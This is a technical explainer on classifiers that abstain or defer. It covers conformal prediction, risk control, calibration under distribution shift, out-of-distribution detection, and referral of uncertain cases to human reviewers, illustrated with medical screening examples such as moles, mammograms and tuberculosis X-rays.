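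The true label is in the set for at least 90% of new cases. The only assumption is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, as it is when they are random draws from one source. The true label's score for the new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls within the cutoff if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one produces large sets.

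The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, not the share of inputs that the classifier answers.) If the scores have no ties, the true coverage from one calibration set of 99 cases varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A guarantee on average is weaker than a bound at 95% confidence, though it needs less data. For an allowed miss rate of 0.1%, 999 calibration cases are enough, compared with 2,995 for the bound, but a developer who uses 999 cannot be 95% sure that the true miss rate is below 0.1%.

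### What the 90% does not cover

Prediction sets can contain the true label for 90% of cases overall but for a much smaller share of one group. Suppose 1,000 moles include 100 melanomas, and the sets contain the true label for 840 of the 900 other moles and 60 of the 100 melanomas. The overall rate is then 90%, as promised, but the rate for melanomas is only 60%.

Class-wise calibration fixes this by giving each label its own cutoff, taken from the calibration cases of that class. The rank argument then applies within the class, so at least 90% of melanomas get a set that includes "melanoma". However, the sets become larger. For example, if the cutoff for melanoma drops to a probability of 0.04, a mole with 0.93 for "benign" and 0.05 for "melanoma" gets both labels. At a 10% allowance, a class with fewer than nine calibration cases has no usable cutoff, so its label goes into every set.

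A developer can calibrate by patient group in the same way, if the group is known when the input arrives. However, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input if the data may have any continuous distribution. The developer therefore has to decide which groups matter, and coverage may still be lower for children with scalp moles than for children in general.

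Single-label sets can be wrong more than 10% of the time even when 90% of all sets contain the correct label. Suppose 500 of 1,000 inputs get a set with every label, which always contains the correct one, and the other 500 get a single label. If 400 of the single labels are right, 90% of all sets contain the correct label, but a user who acts on the single labels is wrong 20% of the time. In general, if a fraction α of all sets may miss the correct label, the error rate among single-label sets can be as high as α divided by the share of inputs that get one.

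Some systems answer only when the prediction set holds exactly one label, as the two-class method of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues does. Using prediction sets this way does not by itself guarantee an error rate among the answered cases, a distinction Bai and Jin (2026) draw in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. A developer who uses sets as a reject option should therefore measure the error rate of the single-label answers on labelled data and apply the exact bound to it.

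### Conformal risk control

Some mistakes are matters of degree. A program that outlines polyps in images of the bowel may miss 5% of a polyp's pixels or all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to such losses. They assume that the system has a setting λ that makes it more cautious, for example by marking more pixels, and that a higher λ never increases the loss on any case. If the loss is at most B, the developer picks the smallest λ for which

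(n × average loss + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The formula assigns the new case the worst possible loss. If the average loss over all n + 1 cases is still acceptable, it is also acceptable with the actual loss, and exchangeability means the same bound applies to the new case's expected loss. With 99 cases, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the losses on those cases may total at most 9. When each loss is either 0 or 1, that permits nine misses, which gives the 90th smallest score again.

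A test of the method on polyp images used 1,000 calibration images and a 10% allowance for missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Although the average met the target, that spread means a little under half of the splits probably exceeded 10%. A hospital has only one calibration set, so it may prefer a bound on the miss rate that holds with a stated probability.

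### Why selective risk needs a different proof

The condition that more caution never hurts is essential. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this condition allows the search to start at the boldest setting, move towards the most cautious, and stop at the first one that satisfies the formula. Selective risk breaks the condition because a stricter threshold can increase the risk, as in the first example with ten moles. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, without the condition, the actual loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

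One way to handle non-monotone losses is to replace each case's loss with the largest value it takes at the current setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same step to the average loss. The second method gives a lower risk curve, but its cutoff omits the correction for sample size. Replacing the individual losses works well only when they are already nearly monotone, and it is useless for selective risk, as the following loss shows.

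*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. If the average loss is at most α, so is the error rate among the answered cases. However, this loss can rise as the confidence threshold gets stricter, and the usual repair is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. Because the classifier eventually abstains on every case, every repaired loss is at least α. The correction for finite sample size then raises the average above α, so no threshold passes.

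Angelopoulos instead showed that the guarantee depends on stability. If removing one calibration case hardly changes the chosen threshold, the expected loss exceeds α by only a small amount β. A score that ranks well tends to be stable, because the error rate clearly crosses α at one point. If the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds, removing a single case can change the chosen threshold substantially.

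In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy, Angelopoulos compared three methods over 100 random draws of the data. Uncorrected conformal risk control gave accuracy slightly below 90%, and a version that lowered α by the estimated β of 0.006 gave accuracy slightly above it. The third method, Learn-then-Test, corrects for multiple tests and bounds the risk with a stated probability, here 90%. It was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

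The uncorrected method looks almost safe because β is small, but the estimate of β comes from resampling the calibration set. Angelopoulos does not prove that such estimates are reliable, leaving that to future work. The β also applies to an average over all inputs, so if the classifier answers only half of them, an excess of 0.006 can mean an extra error rate of 0.012 among the answers.

### Total errors or errors per answer

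Bai and Jin offer guaranteed limits on two kinds of risk. Marginal deployment risk is the expected loss from answered cases, averaged over all inputs, including rejected ones. It extends the generalised risk described earlier to graded losses. Selective deployment risk is the expected average loss per answered case in a batch, with the average counted as zero if the system answers none.

With 1,000 moles, a 1% limit on marginal risk allows ten errors in total, even if the system answers only 20 cases and gets half of them wrong, which is a selective risk of 50%. Bai and Jin recommend limiting marginal risk when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and selective risk when every answered case should be low-risk.

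SCoRE uses the calibration data to compute a number E for each new case. E is never negative, and the expected value of loss times E is at most 1. To keep marginal risk at or below α, the system answers only when E is at least 1/α. The loss of each answered case is then at most α × loss × E, so the expected loss can't exceed α. For selective risk, SCoRE adapts a procedure that statisticians use to limit the share of false findings among many tests.

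SCoRE works with graded losses such as squared error, and it does not need a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. But both guarantees hold only on average, like those of conformal prediction, so neither ensures with 95% confidence that the error rate for a particular calibration set stays below the limit.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems with two settings, one that controls the output, such as the size of a label set, and one that determines whether the system abstains. The developer lists the possible pairs of settings in advance and states the value of an answer and the cost of an abstention. The certificate covers both settings together. If they are tuned one after the other, a bound for the first may no longer hold once the second has changed which cases the system answers.

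## When the inputs differ from the training data

The corrections, thresholds and guarantees described so far assume that the calibration data resemble the inputs the classifier receives in use. This assumption can fail when a hospital buys a new camera, takes referrals from other clinics, or sees a patient whose disease is not among the classifier's classes, and how much less reliable the methods become depends on the kind of change.

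| Change | Calibration | Ranking | Effect of the old threshold | Conformal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conditions, same classes | Usually lost | Often worse | Coverage and selective risk both change | Lost |
| New class frequencies | Lost, but often repairable | Order by confidence can change | Coverage and selective risk both change | Kept only with class-wise cutoffs |
| Unknown classes | Any confidence is too high | Depends on whether the score detects them | Every accepted case is an error | The set cannot contain the true label |

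### New conditions, new frequencies and unknown classes

Researchers use the term covariate shift for a change in the inputs that leaves the set of classes unchanged. *Know When to Abstain* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats that then has to label paintings of cats.

Covariate shift can ruin calibration even if no individual case changes. Suppose a classifier gives some moles a score of 0.90, and correctly labels 95% of those on the back and 75% of those on the scalp. If three quarters of these moles are on the back, 90% of the labels are correct and the score is calibrated. In a clinic where three quarters are on the scalp, only 80% are correct. A new camera can do more harm, because it can also change a given mole's score. In both situations, the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds.

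A change in class frequencies is easier to correct, provided that each class still looks the same. By Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies the predicted odds of malignancy by the odds in the new population and divides by the odds in the training data. Suppose 10% of the training moles were malignant, but only 1% of the moles in a screening programme are. The predicted odds are then multiplied by (1/99) ÷ (1/9), or 1/11. A mole with a 50% probability of malignancy drops to 8%, and one with 92% drops to 51%. The first mole is now fairly safe to call benign, and the most doubtful cases are those the classifier originally scored near 92%.

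A developer who doesn't know the new frequency can estimate it without labels. In the earlier example with 100 moles, the classifier found 6 of 10 malignant moles (60%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 90 benign ones (5.6%), so it called 11% of all moles malignant. If that share falls to 8% and the error rates haven't changed, the developer can estimate that about 4.5% of the moles are malignant.

When only the class proportions change, class-wise conformal cutoffs keep their coverage guarantee because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, but a single cutoff does not. In the earlier conformal example, which used a single cutoff, the sets contained the true label for 93% of other moles but only 60% of melanomas. In a specialist clinic where half the cases are melanomas, overall coverage would fall from 90% to 77%.

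A classifier has no correct label to choose for an input from an unknown class, so any answer it gives is an error. Suppose it answers 700 inputs from known classes and makes 7 errors, a selective risk of 1%. If it also answers 10 inputs from unknown classes, its selective risk rises to 17 in 710, or 2.4%. A correction fitted to the known classes does not reveal this increase.

### Why a network can be most confident far from its data

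In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, confidence eventually rises as inputs become less familiar, although one would expect it to fall. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, the network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constants.

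Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them. From then on, the logit of class k is

α × (vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are the weights and constant for that region. Unless two classes tie for the largest vₖ·x, which almost never happens, the leading class pulls away from the others in proportion to α, and its softmax value approaches 1.

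For example, suppose the logits in the last region are 0.3α + 1 for "benign" and 0.1α + 2 for "malignant". The network then gives "benign" a probability of 50% at α = 5, 95% at α = 20 and 99.99% at α = 50. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this rise in confidence. With a temperature of 3, the probability still reaches 99.99%, but at α = 140. The logit gap also grows with α, whereas RelSim falls towards zero far from the prototypes.

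Hein and colleagues tested the effect by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images. But when the researchers clipped the enlarged noise to that range, the networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. The theorem applies more directly to measurements without a fixed range, such as a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit. It does not cover transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

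Hein and colleagues also proved that a network becomes almost undecided far from the training data if it computes its logits only from Gaussian similarities to the training examples, without the constant that an SVM adds. For ordinary networks, they proposed a training method that penalises confidence on noise images and on the most confidently classified image it can find near each one. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on noise from 82% to 10%, the minimum with ten classes, without increasing the error rate. Scaling up the inputs still produced 99.9% confidence, at a median factor of 45. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a proof that a suitably designed extra class removes the problem, because it dominates the original classes far from the data.

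### Calibration under moderate shift

In practice, most shifts are far milder than a hundredfold increase in every input. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of confidence methods under such shifts. The researchers distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, and also tested text and advertising data.

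Accuracy and calibration both declined as the distortions grew, with every method the researchers used. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted images, but the ECE rose steeply as distortion increased. On the advertising data, its Brier score under shift was worse than the uncorrected network's. Ensembles were the most robust on most tasks, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

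More recent networks can become better calibrated when the inputs shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image networks with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

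The improvement in calibration comes partly from two errors offsetting each other. Shift lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, which brings an underconfident network closer to calibration. For example, a network's confidence might be 80% when it is right 90% of the time. If shift lowers its accuracy to 80% and leaves its confidence unchanged, its calibration error disappears, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

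Correcting a network's underconfidence on ordinary images removes its protection against overconfidence on distorted ones. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion. These findings may not apply to medical images. On four collections of such images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new.

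Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks for eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners and different tissue stains. For single networks, the most effective correction added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set. These numbered about 10% of the calibration images. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a method designed to handle it.

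However, the textures often worsened calibration on familiar data, probably because they push the correction towards lower confidence, which suits data on which accuracy has fallen but is too cautious elsewhere. They also often worsened calibration in ensembles of three networks, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend scaling each network's temperature before averaging, without the textures. Starting from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, also improved calibration under shift. Class frequencies changed in four of the eight tasks, but always along with something else, so the study does not isolate their effect.

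### Distance in feature space

Instead of relying on logits, a developer can measure how unfamiliar an input is. The network converts the training data into features, and the developer compares the features of each new input with the stored ones. There are two common measures:

- The Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class average, relative to the natural spread of the features. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 counts as five standard deviations in the first but only half of one in the second.
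- The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to, say, the 50th closest training example. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes.

Researchers developed scores based on the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances to detect inputs from outside the training distribution, but a classifier does not necessarily get such inputs wrong. It may correctly label a strange drawing of a dog and mislabel an ordinary photograph. Shin and Kim tested how well confidence scores identify errors on shifted images with known classes. On a vision transformer, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.42 and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.49, no better than a random order. On a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.81, still below the 0.85 of softmax.

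### CANARY

CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, adds a feature distance to softmax confidence instead of replacing it. Its purpose is to pick up the changes in features that, as described earlier, leave softmax confidence the same, just as walking along a contour line leaves a hiker's altitude the same. Its first steps remove the part of the features that softmax already reflects. For the vision transformer, with its 768 features, the procedure is as follows:

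1. Collect the features of all training images that the network labels correctly. Find the 512 directions along which these features vary most.
2. For a new image, subtract the average features and remove the part that lies along those 512 directions. The rest is the residual.
3. Measure the distance from this residual to the 100th nearest residual among the training images of the predicted class.
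4. Turn the distance into a typicality value s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert softmax confidence in the same way, so that s_m is low when few such images had a lower confidence.
5. Combine the two values as w × ln s_m + (1 − w) × ln s_r, with the weight w that ranks ordinary validation images best.

Suppose w is 0.9. An image with s_m = 0.60 and s_r = 0.50 scores −0.53. A second image has a slightly higher softmax confidence (s_m = 0.65), but its residual is very unusual for the predicted class (s_r = 0.01). It scores −0.85, so the system would reject it first.

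Step 3 uses neighbours because no single formula fitted the residuals of every network, and some networks' residuals had far more extreme values than a normal distribution would have. Restricting the comparison to the predicted class matters most on natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify, comparing residuals with those from all classes made the vision transformer's combined score perform worse than softmax alone.

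The main test evaluated five networks on 75 combinations of image distortion and intensity, plus ImageNet-A and a collection of artistic renditions. Softmax alone had the better e-AURC in only three of these 385 comparisons, which were mentioned earlier. The table gives averages over the 77 conditions for three of the networks.

| Network | e-AURC, softmax | e-AURC, CANARY | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, CANARY |
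|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.0582 | 0.0578 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0614 | 0.0569 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0875 | 0.0780 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

The gains are reliable but small. They are reliable partly because the weight on softmax was as high as 0.95 for networks whose softmax already ranked well, so the combined score could hardly differ from softmax. The weight was 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, which gained most. The 385 conditions are also far from independent, since most are distorted copies of the same images.

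CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per image and needs no labelled examples of the shift, so it is easy to try. However, the comparison with 19 other scores did not include the logit gap, a stronger baseline than softmax on ImageNet. CANARY also can't detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class, and the tests did not include unknown classes.

### Comparing right and wrong answers

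*Know When to Abstain* starts from a result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be how common an input like x is among the classifier's right answers, and p_w(x) how common it is among its wrong ones. Of all rules that reject a given share of right answers, the one that lets through the fewest wrong answers accepts an input when

p_c(x) ÷ p_w(x)

is above a threshold. If a certain kind of image makes up 4% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, its ratio is 4. A kind that makes up 2% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones has a ratio of 0.5, so the system should reject it first, even if both kinds are equally unusual.

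The two distributions are unknown, so the paper approximates the ratio with distances. One version compares an input's Mahalanobis distances from the averages of correctly and incorrectly classified training examples. The other compares its distances from the nearest examples in each group. If an input's nearest correctly classified examples are 2 units away and its nearest misclassified ones are 4 units away, its score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. Adding the logit gap to either version improved the results on images. The table gives the AURC as average selective risk, on test sets that mix ordinary and shifted data.

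| Classifier and data | Softmax | Logit gap | Best distance score alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, seven image collections | 8.4% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| EVA, four image collections | 5.4% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 13.9% | 14.1% | 14.2% | 13.6% |

On images, the logit gap alone provided most of the improvement over softmax. The distances added another 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, a useful gain for a method that requires no retraining. In theory, the ratio covers shifted inputs too, but the developer estimates it from training data. If a new camera causes a new kind of error, there will be no stored examples of it. An accurate network may also make too few training errors to estimate p_w well, a problem ConfidNet also has.

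### When rejection widens the gap between groups

A shift can also affect one group more than others, and a reject option may widen the gap. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five data sets in which networks rely on misleading associations. In one, the task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for tubes and other devices. It then misses the fluid in patients without a device, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

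Rejection raised average accuracy on all five data sets, but it helped the worst-performing group less or harmed it. On a task about pairs of sentences, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. On a task of recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

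Rejecting low-confidence answers can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another. Suppose each answer has a value equal to its confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. A confidence threshold of 1 then rejects every answer with a value between −1 and 1. If the values in one group follow a bell curve centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. If a second group has the same standard deviation but is centred at −0.5, most of its answers are wrong and the confident ones are wrong more often, so accuracy falls from 31% to 18%. For bell curves, rejection raises accuracy that starts above 50% and lowers accuracy that starts below it. Jones and colleagues proved a more general result for symmetric distributions.

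Rejection improved accuracy in every group when the networks were trained with a method that aims for equal accuracy across groups. This method needs group labels during training, which a hospital may not have, and it can address only groups that someone has thought to record. Changing the rejection threshold instead would not correct the network's confident errors in groups it classifies poorly.

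### The limits of detecting unknown classes

A detector's success depends heavily on which unknown classes the researcher chooses for the test. Hein and colleagues set a threshold at which a CIFAR-10 network accepted 95% of ordinary test images, then showed it other images. The table gives the share of these that the network wrongly accepted.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Training against confident noise |
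|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82% | 0% |
| House numbers | 78% | 12% |
| Classrooms | 67% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 71% |

The special training solved the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for images of house numbers, but it did not help with classrooms or with CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10. These networks date from 2018, but the difficulty is general. A useful detector has to accept most inputs from the known classes, and an unknown class may fall within the region it accepts. If a rare tumour looks exactly like a benign mole in photographs, no score computed from a photograph can separate the two. Guaranteeing that a detector detects every unknown class would therefore require an assumption about how such classes differ from the known ones.

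Models that estimate how common each kind of input is have the same limit. Hein and colleagues cite studies in which such models rated images from outside the training data as highly plausible.

False alarms are a further problem when unknown classes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 88% of unknown inputs and wrongly flags 5% of known ones, as the specially trained network did with house numbers. If one input in 1,000 is unknown, 100,000 inputs produce 88 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

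### Checks before deployment and signs of shift

A random split of the development data tests none of this, because both parts share the same cameras, hospitals and classes. Before deployment, a developer should

- hold out a whole hospital or device, and measure calibration, coverage and selective risk there at the planned threshold, with and without the temperature correction
- recalculate the results for the class frequencies expected in use
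- leave one known class out of training, and count how many of its cases the classifier accepts
- feed in broken inputs, such as blank images and values in the wrong unit
- report coverage and selective risk for each group, with the number of accepted cases.

Operators can look for signs of shift without labels by tracking changes in the rejection rate, the mix of predicted classes, average confidence and feature distances. Suppose the classifier is expected to answer 80% of 1,000 cases a week. Chance alone typically moves the number answered by about 13, so a fall from 800 to 720 calls for an investigation. Chance variation is larger when some patients return several times.

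Accuracy can fall while confidence, and therefore the rejection rate, stays the same. The only direct check is to obtain the true labels for a random sample of accepted cases. If selective risk rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of errors in 500 such cases rises from 5 to 15. An alarm set at 11 or more errors would detect this rise about 88% of the time, and would go off in about 1% of samples if the risk were still 1%. After a confirmed shift, the developer needs labelled cases from the new conditions to refit the correction and retest the threshold.

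## Handing doubtful cases to people

A reject option prevents errors only if people do better on the rejected cases than the classifier would have. Developers can involve people in two ways. With advice, a person sees the classifier's label and confidence for every case and makes the decision, which saves little work. With referral, the classifier decides the cases it is confident about and people see only the rest, which saves work but leaves the automated answers unchecked.

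### Showing people the classifier's confidence

If people knew how reliable each answer was, they could follow the classifier on easy cases and use their own judgement on doubtful ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this idea with 72 online workers. Each worker judged whether 40 people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. The workers answered first, then saw information about a model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it is right about similar people.

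Showing workers the model's confidence changed when they relied on the model. Above 80% confidence, workers who saw the values chose the model's answer more often than workers who did not. Those without the values relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. However, seeing the values did not measurably improve the accuracy of the final answers. With 36 workers who saw the values and 36 who did not, the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points, but probably not a large one.

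The workers may have had too little to add. On their own they were right 65% of the time, against 75% for the model, and they were less accurate at every level of model confidence. In a two-class task, exactly one side is right when the two disagree, so the model must have been right in most disagreements even when its confidence was lowest. Anyone going by the confidence value alone would therefore have done best to follow the model every time. Zhang and colleagues also gave some workers a fact that their version of the model lacked, marital status, but this made no clear difference. The extra fact was worth little, since the model was only one percentage point less accurate without it.

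*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar problem with AI answers and explanations. Participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time, a clear improvement. They would have done much better by copying every answer, if the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants.

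People who were surer of their own answer were less likely to follow the AI. Each one-point rise in their initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%, which would turn an even chance into a 37% chance. This is sensible if people's confidence is a good guide to when they are right.

However, displaying the AI's confidence can change how confident people are in their own decisions. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's, and that the shift could persist after the AI was gone. The shift also affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Immediate feedback on whether each decision was right weakened the shift, but a doctor may wait days for a biopsy result and may never learn what happened to a patient sent home.

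Miscalibrated values can therefore do harm in two ways. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence on a group of cases where it is right 70% of the time, and a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. If the doctor follows the classifier, accuracy on these cases falls by ten percentage points. If the doctor's own confidence also rises towards 90%, the doctor loses the doubt that would have served as a warning. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model was well calibrated, so their experiment measured the effect of displaying confidence under favourable conditions.

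### The arithmetic of referral

Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 cases. If 2,000 low-confidence cases, containing 350 of the errors, are referred to human reviewers, 150 errors remain among the 8,000 automated answers. The classifier's error rate on the referred cases is 17.5% (350 in 2,000), so referral reduces total errors only if the reviewers' error rate on those cases is lower.

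| Reviewers' error rate on the rejected cases | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 250 |
| 12% | 240 | 390 |
| 17.5% | 350 | 500 |
| 20% | 400 | 550 |

Rejected cases, such as blurred photographs, are often hard for people too, so reviewers may improve on the 17.5% error rate by less than expected. Reviewers who err on 4% of all 10,000 cases might err on 12% of the rejected ones and 2% of the others. With referral, the total would then be 390 errors, only slightly fewer than the 400 these reviewers would make by reading every case themselves. The main benefit would be an 80% cut in their work. A developer should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on rejected cases rather than rely on their overall accuracy.

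The threshold can also be too strict even when reviewers make fewer errors than the classifier on the rejected cases as a whole. Suppose a stricter threshold would reject another 500 cases, and the classifier is wrong on 15 of them. Reviewers with a 5% error rate on these cases would get 25 wrong, so sending the cases for review would add ten errors and more work.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, mentioned earlier, shows how much a benchmark can measure without reviewers. It compares one network with the average of two on 917 images of single cells, 675 of them abnormal. The single network made 31 errors and the average made 25. When the researchers ranked the answers from most to least confident, the single network's first error came after 18.3% of the answers, and the average's came after 72.8%.

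At that point the pair of networks has classified about 668 images correctly and would refer 249, including all 25 that it misclassified. Cytologists, the specialists who examine cells, would improve on the networks only if they misclassified fewer than 25 of the referred images, and nobody measured whether they would.

The 72.8% is also less reassuring than it looks. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, 668 answers without an error show only that the error rate is below about 0.45%, at 95% confidence. Here the position of the first error determined the threshold, so the true rate could be higher. One confident error also limited the single network to 18.3%. The pair's lower AURC in all five parts of the data is better evidence in its favor.

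If the networks classified every image, the pair would miss 14 abnormal cells and the single network would miss 10, although the pair would make fewer errors in total. At 72.8% coverage, the pair refers all 14 to a person. A clinic would still have to retest the threshold on its own patients, because most cells in real screening are normal.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes perfect reviewers, so it uses only the classifier's probability of error. Learning to defer also estimates the reviewer's probability of error, and refers a case when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the classifier. Suppose the classifier has a 70% chance of being right about one mole and the dermatologist has a 65% chance. For a second mole, the classifier has a 90% chance and the dermatologist 98%. A confidence threshold would refer the first mole before the second, whereas learning to defer would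 refer only the second.

The reviewer's probability of error has to come from past decisions. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that learns from the diagnostic AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. It doesn't need the images or access to the diagnostic AI's internal workings, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product.

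CoDoC compares the benefit and harm of deferring at each score z. The developer sets a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system finds. Specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, gets the weight 1 − λ. Where the AI would answer "disease", the gain from deferring is

(1 − λ) × H(z) − λ × M(z)

H(z) is the share of all healthy patients who have score z and whom clinicians correctly clear. M(z) is the share of all diseased patients who have score z and whom clinicians miss. Where the AI would answer "disease", H(z) is the gain from deferring to clinicians and M(z) is the loss. Where it would answer "no disease", the gain comes from diseased patients whom clinicians find, and the loss from healthy patients whom they wrongly flag. In both cases, the system defers if the gain outweighs the loss.

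Suppose that, in one band of scores where the AI answers "disease", H is 8% and M is 1%. With equal weights, deferring to clinicians gains 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 points. With λ = 0.9, the result is 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. The system then keeps the AI's answer, because the clinicians' misses outweigh the false alarms they would prevent.

Diseased patients are rare in screening data, so counts for a narrow band of scores are unreliable. CoDoC smooths the counts by counting each past case toward nearby scores as well as its own. In the tests, smoothing made almost no difference with large sets of past cases, but it worked better than a direct search for thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000.

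### What CoDoC achieved on past cases

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion where needed. CoDoC used either the AI's answer or the result of this double reading.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
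| Diagnostic AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading, while false alarms fell from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer. Radiologists would have made 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false alarms, but the fall from 39 to 31 is about 20%.

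At the other setting, specificity drops from 96.1% to 95.1%, which means ten more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, an increase of a quarter. Dvijotham and colleagues call this specificity "non-inferior" because their test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, but that label obscures the rise in false alarms.

CoDoC's results were more mixed in tuberculosis screening. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists read chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC improved the specificity of three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without an appreciable loss of sensitivity. It did not improve the other two, which were the strongest and clearly better than the radiologists.

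To see whether any rule could have helped those two, the researchers fitted CoDoC directly to the test cases, an advantage it would not have in real use, and allowed up to ten separate bands of scores for deferral. Even then it hardly improved on the AI alone. A developer can run the same check before hiring reviewers. A failed check rules out only deferral rules based on the AI's confidence score. A rule that also used the patient's age or the image might still identify cases where radiologists do better.

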